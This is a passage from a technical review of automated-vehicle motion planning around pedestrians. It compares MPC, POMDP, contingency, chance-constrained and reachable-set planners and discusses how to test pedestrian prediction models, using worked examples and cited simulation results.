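A weight on each cost determines the driving style. The planner must also keep within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, and avoid the pedestrian. For each moment, it draws one rectangle around the car and another around the pedestrian's predicted position, both enlarged by the uncertainty in their positions. The rectangles must never overlap. If the car is 4.5 m long and the positions along the road are uncertain by 0.2 m for the car and 0.5 m for the pedestrian, the car's centre must stay at least 2.25 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.95 m behind the pedestrian while the pedestrian is in its path.

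The rectangles do not overlap if the pedestrian's rectangle is entirely ahead of the car's, behind it, to its left or to its right. Quadratic programming, the fast method that Jayaraman and colleagues use, cannot directly handle a choice among four conditions. An engineer can solve the problem once with the car passing before the pedestrian and once with it passing after, then use the plan with the lower objective value. One of the four conditions, as printed in their paper, subtracts the car's uncertainty where it should add it.

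Large uncertainty can make the car too cautious. A person walking at 1.5 m/s takes 1.3 s to cross a path 2 m wide. If their predicted position is uncertain by 2 m in each direction, their rectangle blocks the path for about 4 s. A longer prediction horizon is therefore useful only if the prediction stays reasonably precise.

Jayaraman and colleagues illustrate the planner with a pedestrian who accepts a 3.6 s gap. The car starts slowing at 7.9 s on the simulation clock, before the person steps out. At 11.0 s, it speeds up again although the person is still in its lane, because the prediction shows that the lane will be clear when the car arrives. It passes behind them at 13.3 s.

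### How the planner did in simulation

In 2020, Jayaraman and colleagues tested the planner and the rule-based baseline with 500 simulated pedestrians each. Cars appeared 1 to 8 s apart, travelling at 14 to 16 m/s, and about 80% of the pedestrians wanted to cross.

| | MPC | Rule-based baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 411 | 405 |
| Collisions | 0 | 4 |
| Average time to the destination | 9.47 s | 11.14 s |
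| Time to the destination when the pedestrian did not want to cross | 8.74 s | 8.27 s |
| Average closest distance to a crossing pedestrian | 33.7 m | 20.1 m |

MPC was slower only when the pedestrian walked past, because it assumed that everyone near the crosswalk wanted to cross. Each plan took 24.7 ms to compute on average, and our car travels 0.4 m in that time.

The test was too small to establish that the planner is safe. The planner had no collisions in 411 crossings, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.7% (the upper 95% bound), or one in about 140 crossings. Its advantage over the baseline is also uncertain. If both controllers were equally likely to collide, all four collisions would still occur with the baseline about 6% of the time.

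The baseline was also easy to beat. It reacted only after the pedestrian had stepped out, and then always braked for a full stop, even if slowing down would have been enough. Some of MPC's time savings may therefore come from the baseline's stopping rule instead of the predictions. A controller with a time-advantage rule, like the one by Kapania and colleagues, would have been a fairer comparison.

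A more serious problem is that the simulated pedestrians behaved much like the planner's model of them. They decided whether to cross in the predictor's decision zone, at the moment a gap started. Jayaraman and colleagues mention no separate model for these decisions, so the pedestrians probably used the same gap-acceptance model as the predictor. If so, the planner had to handle chance variation but no systematic prediction errors. No simulated pedestrian stepped out in the middle of a gap, crossed because the car had slowed down, or turned back halfway. The absence of collisions is therefore evidence that the planning works when the pedestrian model is right, but it is weak evidence about the risk to real people. The simulated pedestrians of Wang and colleagues, who keep revising their decision, would be a harder test.

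In their follow-up study, *Automated Vehicle Behavior Design for Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues used the hybrid automaton both to simulate pedestrians and to predict their behaviour. They compared seven weightings of safety, progress and comfort in 200 runs each. The safety cost depended on the car's distance from a pedestrian in its lane. About 1% of runs ended in a collision under two of the weightings, neither of which included the safety cost. With nearly all the weight on safety, the car took 9.75 s to reach its destination, compared with 7.46 s when only progress counted.

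### Making sure that the car can always stop

These collisions happened even though the planner's constraints ruled them out. If someone steps out closer than the car can stop, no plan satisfies the constraints. Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments*, set out conditions under which a planner that has a safe plan now will always have one later. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility. Two of the conditions concern other road users:

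1. New predictions may only shrink the region where a pedestrian could be at a given moment. They must never add places that the earlier prediction ruled out.
2. Every plan must end in a state that the car can safely stay in, such as standing still in a suitable place.

The hybrid automaton violates the first condition. When it predicts that a person will reject a gap, it leaves the road free for the car. If the person steps out after all, the next prediction blocks space that the car was planning to use. Reachable sets satisfy the condition if the pedestrian stays within the assumed limits on their motion, but they make the car drive more cautiously (see the section on planning while the pedestrian's intent is uncertain).

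The second condition matters when the car times its arrival to pass just behind a pedestrian. In the example with the car 62 m away, if the pedestrian stops in the lane after 3 s, the car is 21 m away, travelling at 11.8 m/s, and must brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time. If the pedestrian stops after 4 s, the car must brake at 5.6 m/s². A planner that relies on gentle braking should therefore check at every step that a hard stop is still possible after allowing for the brake delay.

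Batkovic and colleagues ran their planner in real time on a test vehicle. The planner optimises comfort over a shorter period, then extends the plan until the car reaches a safe state. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) uses the same structure in a simulated encounter with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Its planner optimises comfort and progress over 1 s, but the full plan covers 5 s and must end with the car stopped. Our car can stop in that time by braking at 3.1 m/s².

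That paper also ranks constraints by priority, for when the car cannot satisfy all of them. A developer could let the planner exceed its comfort limits first and reduce the required distance to the pedestrian last. Without such a ranking, the optimiser may return no plan in an emergency. The car needs a separate emergency-braking system in any case.

### Planners from 2025 and 2026

*Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making* (Varga, Brand and colleagues, 2025) tested MPC with real people and a simulated car. Participants walked towards a street projected on a wall and used a joystick to show how much they wanted to cross. They encountered three controllers: MPC with a pedestrian model based on gap acceptance, a rule-based controller that also used the joystick signal, and a cautious controller that did not use the signal and stopped for anyone near the road.

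MPC did no better than the rule-based controller. When participants hesitated and then let the car go first, the encounter took 17.2 s on average with MPC, 16.1 s with the rule-based controller and 29.7 s with the cautious one. When they hesitated and then crossed, it took 27.5 s with MPC, 18.9 s with the rule-based controller and 28.5 s with the cautious one. The difference between MPC and the rule-based controller was not statistically significant in either case. Some encounters with MPC took very long because people hesitated halfway across and the car kept adjusting its speed. Of the 24 participants, 14 preferred the rule-based controller, five preferred MPC and five preferred the cautious controller.

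This MPC's pedestrian model multiplies the normal walking speed by the probability of crossing, so it predicts that someone with a 50% chance of crossing will walk at half speed. This has the same flaw as averaging two possible paths, described earlier.

Until the pedestrian enters the crossing zone, the planner also requires less distance from them when it estimates a weaker intent to cross. To prevent a standstill, it lowers this estimate the longer the person waits. If the estimate fell by 10% per second, a required distance of 5 m would shrink to 1.7 m after 10 s. The full distance applies again when the person enters the zone, but by then the car may be too close to keep it. An engineer should instead let the car move off slowly after a long wait while keeping the full distance.

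A well-tuned rule-based controller is a sensible first choice for a slow vehicle that meets one pedestrian at a time. The case for MPC is stronger at 15.6 m/s, where a car that waits for the pedestrian to move often has to brake hard.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that the car's plan depends on the pedestrian's path, which also depends on the plan. A neural network predicts the pedestrian's path using the car's planned motion as an input, and the software repeatedly updates the plan and the prediction.

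The planner gets its safety margins from conformal prediction. This method measures a model's errors on examples not used for training, finds the distance that, say, 85% of them stay below, and uses it as the margin around the next prediction. The 85% guarantee can fail if the car drives differently from the car in the examples, because pedestrians then behave differently. Wang, Feng and colleagues therefore calculate separate margins for different situations and widen each one to allow for this change.

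In 200 simulated runs per setting, with one, five or nine pedestrians, the car succeeded 99.5% to 100% of the time. However, the method is not ready for our car. It predicts only 1 s ahead, and its vehicle model changes speed instantly, ignoring the time a car takes to brake. Computing took 99 to 117 ms on average, but the planner was supposed to update every 100 ms. The training examples also came from the same simulator as the test, so the pedestrians again behaved like those in the training data.

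Other planners account for several possible paths. Contingency MPC computes two or more plans that share their first step. If a person at the kerb may either wait or cross, the vehicle drives on in one plan and stops in the other, and the shared first step must keep both options open. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes extensions to multimodal predictions but considers real-time use in dense traffic still difficult. In a test with a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians, *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) found that including uncertainty made trips slightly longer, while planning around a single predicted path led to overconfident plans.

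A planner can also choose the car's motion to encourage a particular reaction from a pedestrian. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) describes software that plans such a motion, estimates how likely the pedestrian is to cross in response, and can reject the motion if it is unlikely to have the intended effect. The method has only run in simulation so far, and a car using it would still need to be able to stop if the pedestrian reacts differently.

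### Distracted pedestrians

A pedestrian looking at a phone may slow down or stop in the road without noticing the car. This is a problem for any planner that assumes a constant walking speed when timing the car's arrival. In *Can automated driving prevent crashes with distracted Pedestrians?*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2022) simulated such encounters at mid-block crosswalks, using walking speeds from field surveys. When distracted pedestrians changed speed markedly, a rule-based planner had a serious conflict in 5.1% of cases and a crash in 1.4%.

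A planner trained by reinforcement learning was much safer but braked too hard and too often. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by combining it with a rule-based acceleration value. They attribute the combined planner's safety to the car slowing down before it had detected anyone at the crosswalk. Slowing from 15.6 to 12 m/s, for example, reduces the stopping distance from 24 m to 14 m when the car brakes at 5 m/s². Slowing early causes some delay, but the car does not have to recognise that a pedestrian is distracted.

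A vehicle that can recognise distracted pedestrians can leave more room around them. In *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026), a mobile robot classifies people as attentive or distracted from the positions of their joints. It keeps a standard margin around attentive people and a larger one around distracted people. An engineer could likewise enlarge a distracted pedestrian's rectangle in a car's MPC. The standard margin has to be safe even for distracted people, because the classifier will sometimes mistake them for attentive ones.

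Another option is to warn the pedestrian. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) describes a test with a real vehicle on a campus in Linz, Austria. Ten people repeatedly crossed the vehicle's fixed track while distracted by a trivia app and, in some trials, headphones. In some trials, they received a warning when they entered the area in front of the vehicle. A planner should not rely on such warnings, because pedestrians may not notice them and an app can only reach people who have it open.

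## Planning while the pedestrian's intent is uncertain

Suppose a person at the kerb has a 30% chance of stepping out in front of the car. The planner has to choose a speed before it is clear whether they will. It could plan only for the more likely outcome or choose a speed that is safe whatever the person does, and both approaches can fail badly.

Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) give an example of the first failure in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*. A vehicle approaches a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Its belief, the probabilities it assigns to what it cannot observe, is 51% that the pedestrian will stay there and 49% that they will cross. The vehicle accelerates to pass. When the pedestrian starts to turn, the probability of crossing rises to 65% and the vehicle brakes, but it is going too fast to stop in time. The probabilities were reasonable throughout,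 but the planner treated a 51% chance as a certainty. Bandyopadhyay, Jie and colleagues also report, in *Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance*, that planning for the most likely behaviour often fails to produce a safe manoeuvre, as does reacting only to how close the pedestrian is.

Guarding against every outcome can leave the vehicle unable to move. Someone who may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of 113 m² after 3 s, and a few such circles block a whole pedestrian street. This is the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause analysed in 2010. Trautman, Ma and colleagues explain in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that predicting each person separately makes the uncertainty grow until no safe and efficient route remains.

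### Slowing down to learn more

The car can also ease off, watch the person and brake only if necessary. Suppose the penalty is 1 for braking, 100 for hitting the pedestrian and 0.2 for easing off. Assume also that easing off reveals the person's intent early enough for the car to brake.

| Action | Cost if the person waits | Cost if they cross | Average cost at a 30% chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
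| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Brake at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease off, then brake if they cross | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

If b is the probability that the pedestrian crosses, the average costs are 100b for carrying on, 1 for braking and 0.2 + b for easing off. Easing off therefore has the lowest average cost when b is between about 0.002 and 0.8. A planner that considers only the more likely outcome would carry on whenever b is below 0.5, and one that minimises the worst-case cost would always brake.

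Easing off helps because of the value of information, which is how much a planner's expected penalty falls when information arrives before a decision. With advance knowledge of who would cross, the car would brake for 30% of pedestrians, at an average penalty of 0.3. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to brake for everyone, at a penalty of 1. The information therefore reduces the average penalty by 0.7, and easing off to obtain it adds a penalty of 0.2.

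Easing off only works if the car almost never misses a crosser. If it fails to recognise 2% of them and drives on, the average cost of easing off rises to 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100) = 1.09, and braking at once becomes the better choice. With a more realistic collision cost of 10,000, the car could miss no more than about one crosser in 6,000. No classifier described so far comes close to that when predicting crossings. Easing off is therefore safe only if the car can still stop after it sees the person step out.

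### A POMDP planner on a campus golf cart

A POMDP, the type of model that Wang and colleagues used for their simulated pedestrian, extends this calculation to many time steps and many pedestrians. In the model by Bai and colleagues, the state consists of the vehicle's position, heading and speed, and each pedestrian's position, speed and goal. The vehicle can measure everything except the goals. Bai and colleagues tested the model on a university plaza, where the possible goals were standing still or reaching one of five places, such as a building entrance or a bus stop.

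After each measurement, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal a pedestrian might have, comparing their latest movement with the movement expected for that goal. It keeps every probability slightly above zero so that an unlikely goal can become likely if the pedestrian changes their mind.

The planner then searches a tree of possible futures. The tree branches first on the vehicle's actions, then on what the vehicle might observe, then on its next actions, and so on. The value V of a belief b is

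V(b) = max over actions a of [R(b, a) + γ × Σ p(z | b, a) × V(b′)]

Here, R is the expected immediate reward, z is a possible observation, b′ is the belief after that observation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The planner can choose its actions but not its observations, so the formula takes the maximum over actions and the average over observations. Easing off scores well in this search without a special rule, because the later branches include both braking for a pedestrian who crosses and driving on past one who waits.

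The tree is hard to search because it is so large. With three actions and ten possible observations, it has 30³ = 27,000 end points after three steps. Bai and colleagues had about 10³¹ possible observations, because each one combines the positions of up to six pedestrians. Their search algorithm, DESPOT, draws a limited number of random scenarios and keeps only the branches that occur in them. With 50 scenarios, the tree with ten possible observations shrinks to at most 27 × 50 = 1,350 end points. DESPOT explores the most promising branches first and, when time runs out, returns the best plan it has found.

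To simplify the search further, a separate program chooses the path, and the POMDP only sets the acceleration to 0.5, 0 or −0.5 m/s². The vehicle carries out the first action and plans again a third of a second later.

Bai and colleagues tested the planner on a golf cart that drove at up to 1.5 m/s through crowds of almost 30 people. In one encounter, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. The cart kept slowing even after standing still had become the pedestrian's most probable goal, because the remaining chance of a crossing was too risky to ignore. It accelerated only once the estimated probability of standing still was close to 1.

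Bai and colleagues also compared the POMDP with a reactive controller, which chose its speed from the distance to the nearest pedestrian, in more than 10,000 simulated trials. The rate of near misses, defined as approaches within 0.5 m at more than 1 m/s, was 0.43% with the POMDP and 1.92% with the reactive controller. Trips were also faster with the POMDP, taking 38.6 s compared with 48.4 s. The simulated pedestrians followed recorded tracks and could not react to the cart. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the reactive controller was a weak baseline, so the test does not show how much a POMDP gains over a good planner with simpler predictions.

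The golf cart's settings would not suit our car. Braking at 0.5 m/s², a car travelling at 15.6 m/s needs 243 m to stop, so the planner would need a harder braking option. At three updates per second, the car would also travel 5.2 m between decisions.

### Predicting how people will make way

The pedestrians in this POMDP walk to their goals without reacting to the vehicle. In a dense crowd, such a model can still make the vehicle freeze, because people often open a gap only when they see the vehicle coming. Even a perfect forecast of how they would move without the vehicle might contain no free route.

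Trautman and colleagues predict the paths of the robot and the people together. Their model first predicts paths for each person and the robot separately, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that is small when two paths come close at the same moment. In the most probable combination, the robot and the people usually both move aside a little, and the robot follows its path from that combination.

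In tests of the method, a wheeled robot had to travel 6 m through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. It completed 488 runs under five control methods. At about one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed comparably to a human operator with a remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably made some people more careful around it.

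Luo, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *PORCA*, brought cooperation into the POMDP. PORCA builds on a rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). When two agents are on a collision course, the rule finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that avoids the collision, and each of them makes half of it. Luo and colleagues changed the rule in two ways:

- **Responsibility:** A vehicle cannot sidestep, so a pedestrian within 1.5 m of it makes more than half of the change, rising to 95% at contact. If the necessary change is 0.4 m/s, the pedestrian's share is 0.2 m/s at 1.5 m and 0.29 m/s at 0.75 m.
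- **Patience:** Under the original rule, two people who meet head-on may both slow to a halt. PORCA makes slow walking more costly the longer it lasts, so the simulated pedestrian looks for a way around.

Given each pedestrian's true goal, PORCA predicted 80% of 46 recorded tracks with an average error below 0.4 m over 3 s, compared with 76% for the original rule and 52% for the constant-velocity baseline, which does not use goals.

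The table compares the planners' performance among 150 simulated pedestrians heading for seven goals. Each planner had 300 runs, and the collision rates and travel times cover only runs in which the vehicle arrived within six minutes.

| Planner | Runs completed | Collision rate | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 100% | 3.3% | 71 s |
| Path search with constant-velocity predictions | 100% | 2.3% | 50 s |
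| Reactive controller | 82% | 0 | 183 s |
| POMDP, pedestrians ignore the vehicle | 91% | 0 | 105 s |
| POMDP with PORCA | 96% | 0 | 74 s |

Modelling the pedestrians' reactions cut the POMDP's travel time by almost a third. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, because with about 289 completed runs the true collision rate could still be as high as 1%, and because PORCA also controlled the simulated pedestrians, so the planner's model of them was almost exactly right. Luo and colleagues then drove a robot scooter through a campus crowd at up to 1 m/s. They report that it avoided pedestrians in all trials, but not how many trials they ran.

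In another simulation, a crowd stood still in the vehicle's path. The reactive controller waited indefinitely, while the POMDP with PORCA crept forward until people moved aside. Creeping forward is useful at walking pace, but it relies on people noticing the vehicle. Someone looking at a phone may not move, and PORCA assigns that person most of the responsibility for avoiding a collision.

Later POMDPs address this by treating attention as another hidden variable. The planner in *Simulating Autonomous Driving in Massive Mixed Urban Traffic* (2020) estimates where road users are going and how attentive they are. The one in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes attentive road users, who actively avoid collisions, from distracted ones, who do not, and plans the vehicle's path as well as its acceleration. *Intention-Aware Navigation in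 Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) found that controlling speed and heading together gave faster trips among pedestrians than controlling speed alone. Having more actions to choose from makes the search harder, so its planner uses precomputed routes to estimate how good each distant position is.

Some of the 2025 MPC planners described earlier also predict and plan jointly. Like PORCA, the neural planner by Wang, Feng and colleagues succeeded among simulated pedestrians who behaved like those already represented in its model. The planner by Varga and colleagues did no better than a rule-based controller when real people controlled the pedestrian. Researchers therefore still have to show that joint planning keeps its advantage when people do not behave like the model.

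### Plans that share a first step

Contingency planning is a simpler way to keep both options open. It makes one plan for driving on and another for stopping, and the two share their first step. The stopping plan limits how long the car can wait for more information. Our car needs 24 m for a hard stop at 5 m/s² and travels 15.6 m in one second, so it can keep its speed and observe for another second only if it is at least 40 m from the crosswalk, or 48 m with a brake delay of half a second. If the car is closer than that, the shared first step has to include some braking.

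Contingency planning needs far less computation than a POMDP because it considers only a few futures, but the engineer has to assume when the pedestrian's intent will become clear. If the pedestrian is still hesitating by then, the car has to start braking or find a new pair of plans that still includes a stop. The method also protects only against the futures it considers. A car with plans for "waits" and "crosses" may have no safe plan for someone who crosses halfway and turns back.

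### Limits on the probability of a collision

A chance constraint lets the planner choose any plan whose collision probability stays below a limit, such as 1%. This keeps the vehicle from freezing, because the planner can ignore paths the pedestrian is very unlikely to take. The roboticist Fraichard points out that such probabilistic methods suit real-world uncertainty but cannot formally guarantee safety.

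The risk limit has to apply to the whole encounter. If a planner allows a 1% risk at each of 30 time steps, the total risk could be as high as 30%. Keeping the total below 1% requires a limit of about 0.03% per step.

A chance constraint also does not require the car to reduce a risk that is already below the limit, even when slowing slightly would do so. If the limit is 5% and the person has a 4% chance of crossing, the car may carry on at an expected cost of 4 in the earlier example, although easing off would reduce that to 0.24. An engineer can combine the two approaches by minimising the expected cost and using the chance constraint as an upper limit on risk.

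These methods depend on accurate probabilities. If a model assigns a 0.5% probability to crossings that happen 5% of the time, the planner will accept ten times the intended risk, and its calculations will not reveal the error.

### Reachable sets and traffic rules

Planning with reachable sets does not require probabilities. If the car's plan avoids every position a pedestrian could reach, the car cannot hit anyone who keeps within the assumed limits on movement, whatever their intent. However, Fraichard notes that the sets grow with time until they cover every position and leave no safe path.

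In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues make the sets smaller by assuming that pedestrians obey the law. Their method computes where a person could physically go, with a default top speed of 2 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s². It then keeps only the places where traffic rules allow the person to be, such as the sidewalk and any crossing where they have priority. The set therefore includes marked crosswalks without lights, and the car has to be ready to yield there.

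The method drops an assumption when a pedestrian breaks it:

- If someone can no longer stop before the road at 0.6 m/s², the set includes the part of the road within their stopping distance.
- If they go further than that, it includes a corridor 2 m wide straight across the road.
- If they enter a crossing against a red light, it includes all the crossings.
- If they move faster or accelerate harder than assumed, the limits rise above the measured values.

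The correction may come too late. Suppose someone away from a crosswalk walks towards the road at 1.5 m/s. Decelerating at 0.6 m/s², they need 1.9 m to stop, so the prediction leaves the road free, and the car's plan counts as safe, until they are that close to the kerb. If the automated car is then 30 m away, it cannot stop in time, because it needs 32 m with a brake delay of half a second. At constant speed, it would arrive 1.9 s later, when the person is 1 m into the road and in its path.

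Koschi and colleagues give a similar example with a pedestrian who crosses at a red light. At 13.8 m/s, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by swerving into the next lane, but at 12.5 m/s it could still brake in time. Driving slightly slower near people who might break a rule can therefore leave the car room to stop, which the formal guarantee does not require.

The physical limits also need to be chosen carefully, because a pedestrian can accelerate at well over the default limit. A standing person who reaches 1.5 m/s within one second accelerates at 1.5 m/s². After 2 s, they are about 2.3 m into the road, while the limit allows only 1.2 m plus margins for body size and measurement error. In tests on 400 recorded pedestrians, the predicted sets always contained the person's true position, but the check on the vehicle's own recordings covered only people who were walking.

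Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, later raised the acceleration limit to 1 m/s² and ran the predictions on public roads near Munich. The software had to raise the acceleration limit for 6.9% of the 15,650 detected pedestrians and the speed limit for 5.8%. They attribute most of the violations, across all types of road user, to measurement errors and incomplete maps. Pedestrians may therefore have exceeded the limits less often than the software recorded, but a guarantee also fails if the car measures their motion wrongly.

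Researchers call the resulting guarantee legal safety. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines it as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. This helps establish who is at fault, but it does not protect a child who runs into the road. Koschi and colleagues suggest dropping in advance the assumption that a child playing at the roadside will follow the rules, which makes the car more cautious but keeps the guarantee meaningful.

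### Checking every plan while driving

Reachable sets can be used to check another planner's output instead of replacing that planner. In Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, an ordinary planner proposes a comfortable motion based on what people will most likely do. A monitor then calculates how long the car can follow this motion and still escape all the reachable sets, and tries to find a fail-safe manoeuvre from that point, such as braking to a stop. If it finds one, the car may follow the new plan. Otherwise, the car continues with its previous plan, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at the end.

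Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a test car. In one scenario, a foam dummy stood beside the lane and the software simulated a pedestrian stepping out at 1.5 m/s. The car, travelling at 12.2 m/s, swerved into the next lane and then stopped. They had timed the pedestrian's entry so that the car could still swerve. The test therefore shows that the car can perform this manoeuvre, but not how often it will be possible.

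The monitor was also tested on recordings of a human driver to see how often it would interfere in ordinary traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, it failed to verify the driver's motion in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.6%. About half of these cases were false alarms, mostly because the software lacked information about who had priority. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. Only about three of the justified interventions involved a pedestrian suddenly entering the road, too few to judge the monitor's performance with pedestrians.

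A monitor can also repeat the planner's mistakes. Du, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, built a monitor for a small electric vehicle. It estimates the probabilities of three goals, predicts a path to the most probable one, and brakes if the vehicle's reachable set overlaps that path. It predicts 3 s ahead and takes about 0.1 s to compute. If two goals had probabilities of 51% and 49%, it would ignore the path to the second, like the planner at the start of this section. Du and colleagues tested only cases in which the predicted goal was correct. A monitor of this kind should check every goal with more than a negligible probability.

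### Choosing a method

The guarantees differ mainly in what happens when a pedestrian does something unexpected.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions | If a pedestrian behaves differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | Approximately the lowest average cost | Correct pedestrian model and suitable costs | The belief may adapt too late for the car to stop |
| Contingency plan | A feasible plan for each listed path | A complete list, and a clear intent when the plans separate | The car may have no suitable plan |
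| Chance constraint | Collision risk below a limit | Accurate probabilities | The true risk may exceed the limit unnoticed |
| Reachable sets | No collision | Correct limits, rules, map and measurements | The sets grow, and a collision may be unavoidable |
| Monitor with fail-safe manoeuvres | A checked way to reach a safe state | Those of its reachable sets | The stored manoeuvre may no longer be safe |

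Contingency planning is a good starting point for our car at the mid-block crosswalk, because the main uncertainty is whether one person will step out. The probability of that can determine how early the car starts to slow, while a monitor based on reachable sets ensures that it can still stop. The monitor's limit on pedestrian acceleration should come from local recordings and be high enough to cover people who set off quickly from the kerb.

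A shuttle in a pedestrian street can benefit more from a POMDP that models how people make way, because it meets many people at low speed. Its monitor does not need traffic rules. Braking from 3 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 1.1 s to stop the shuttle, including a half-second delay, and a person moving at 2 m/s covers 2.2 m in that time. If the shuttle slows to 1 m/s, it can stop in 0.7 s, while the person covers 1.4 m, so it can keep moving through a denser crowd.

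In such a crowd, a realistic target is passive safety, meaning that the vehicle is stationary if a collision happens. Koschi and Althoff tested this in a parking lot with a car that drove at 2 m/s and always had a verified plan to stop within 1.6 s. It stopped for a pedestrian in its path and drove on after they walked away. Passive safety does not depend on pedestrians obeying any traffic rule, though they can still walk into the stationary vehicle.

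## Testing a model before relying on it

An engineer should test a pedestrian model in stages, each adding something the previous one left out. The first tests should be cheap and harmless, and the model should move to the next stage only after it passes.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training streets | Whether the model learned the behaviour in its recordings | Whether it works anywhere else |
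| Data from a new place | How much worse the predictions get on unfamiliar streets | Whether a planner can use them |
| Replay with a planner | Whether the predictions lead to sensible speeds and braking | How people would have responded to the car |
| Closed-loop simulation | What happens when pedestrian and car react to each other | Whether real people behave like the simulated ones |
| Test track | Whether sensors, software and brakes work together in time | How often dangerous situations arise |
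| Public road | How the car copes with real pedestrians | The rate of rare collisions, unless the test is enormous |

If frames from one person's walk are in both the training and the test data, the model can score well by recognising the scene, so engineers should split recordings by person and preferably also by street. Herman and colleagues set aside 500 tracks for testing, but these came from the same three 2 to 4 km routes as the training tracks, so the scores do not show how the model would do on a different route.

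### How scores on recorded data mislead

Suppose a model predicts two paths. The more probable path, with probability 0.8, ends 4 m from where the person goes, and the other, with probability 0.2, ends 0.3 m away. The best-path error is 0.3 m, the most-probable-path error is 4 m, and the expected error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 3.26 m. A planner that uses only the more probable path is exposed to the 4 m error, while a contingency planner that prepares for both paths can still make good use of the prediction.

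The best-path error ignores probabilities, so it would still be 0.3 m if the model had given the correct path a probability of 0.001. Negative log-likelihood instead penalises a model for assigning a low probability to what happened. For a choice between separate paths, the penalty is −ln(p), which is 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and 6.9 for 0.001.

An average error over everyone near the road can also hide large errors for the few who step into it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people step out. One model has an error of 0.2 m for those who stay on the sidewalk and 3 m for those who step out. Another has errors of 0.3 m and 1.1 m. Both average 0.34 m, but the second is far more useful to a car. An assessor should therefore ask for separate errors for people about to step out and people about to stop.

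Missed crossers and false alarms also need different weights. Suppose that, for the same 1,000 people, model A misses 2 crossers and raises 150 false alarms, while model B misses 5 and raises 40. A is right in 84.8% of cases and B in 95.5%. But if a miss has a weight of 100 and a false alarm a weight of 1, A does better, with a weighted total of 350 against B's 540. If each false alarm causes hard braking and has a weight of 5, B does better, with 700 against A's 950. The weights should therefore depend on the prediction horizon, because a vehicle with less warning has to brake harder.

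Herman and colleagues designed a score based on this trade-off. It is the share of pedestrians' entries into the car's comfort zone that the model predicts while keeping false alarms within the limits described earlier, which are looser for predictions further ahead.

In a toy example of a pedestrian near a zebra crossing, a model that was wrong only about movement along the sidewalk scored 0.298, the same as the correct prediction. A model that was wrong about the crossing scored 0.207. The two faulty models had the same negative log-likelihood, although only the error about the crossing matters for the car.

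On the recordings from southern Germany, a network that used only past motion predicted 82.6% of entries four seconds ahead. With a map, head and body direction, and the distance to the car, it predicted 93.3%. Motion and the map alone reached 91.2%, and adding the other inputs did not improve this significantly. These figures are rough because the 500 test tracks probably included only about 35 crossings, based on the 7% share of crossings in the whole dataset.

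### Checking the probabilities

A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 20% probability happen one time in five. An engineer can check this by taking everyone the model gave about a 20% chance of crossing and counting how many crossed. Out of 200 people, about 40 should cross, though chance alone can move the count between about 29 and 51. If 80 cross, the planner has been treating the risk as half what it actually is. Repeated predictions for the same person, such as ten in one second, do not count as separate cases.

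Low probabilities matter most and are the hardest to check. With the earlier penalties of 1 for braking and 100 for a collision, a car choosing between braking and carrying on should brake whenever the probability of a crossing is above 1%. Among 1,000 people with a predicted probability of 1%, about 10 should cross, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. A test of this size is too small to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

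Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 5% of people cross, a model that assigns everyone a 5% probability of crossing is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish people who will cross from people who won't.

Calibration also depends on how researchers collected the data. Herman and colleagues hired actors to walk near their routes and behave in varied ways. The actors account for about 6% of the tracks but 40% of the crossings. Without them, crossings would have made up about 4.5% of the tracks instead of 7%. Probabilities learned from such recordings need the same kind of correction as the probabilities from the hybrid automaton's gap classifier.

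### What each kind of recording leaves out

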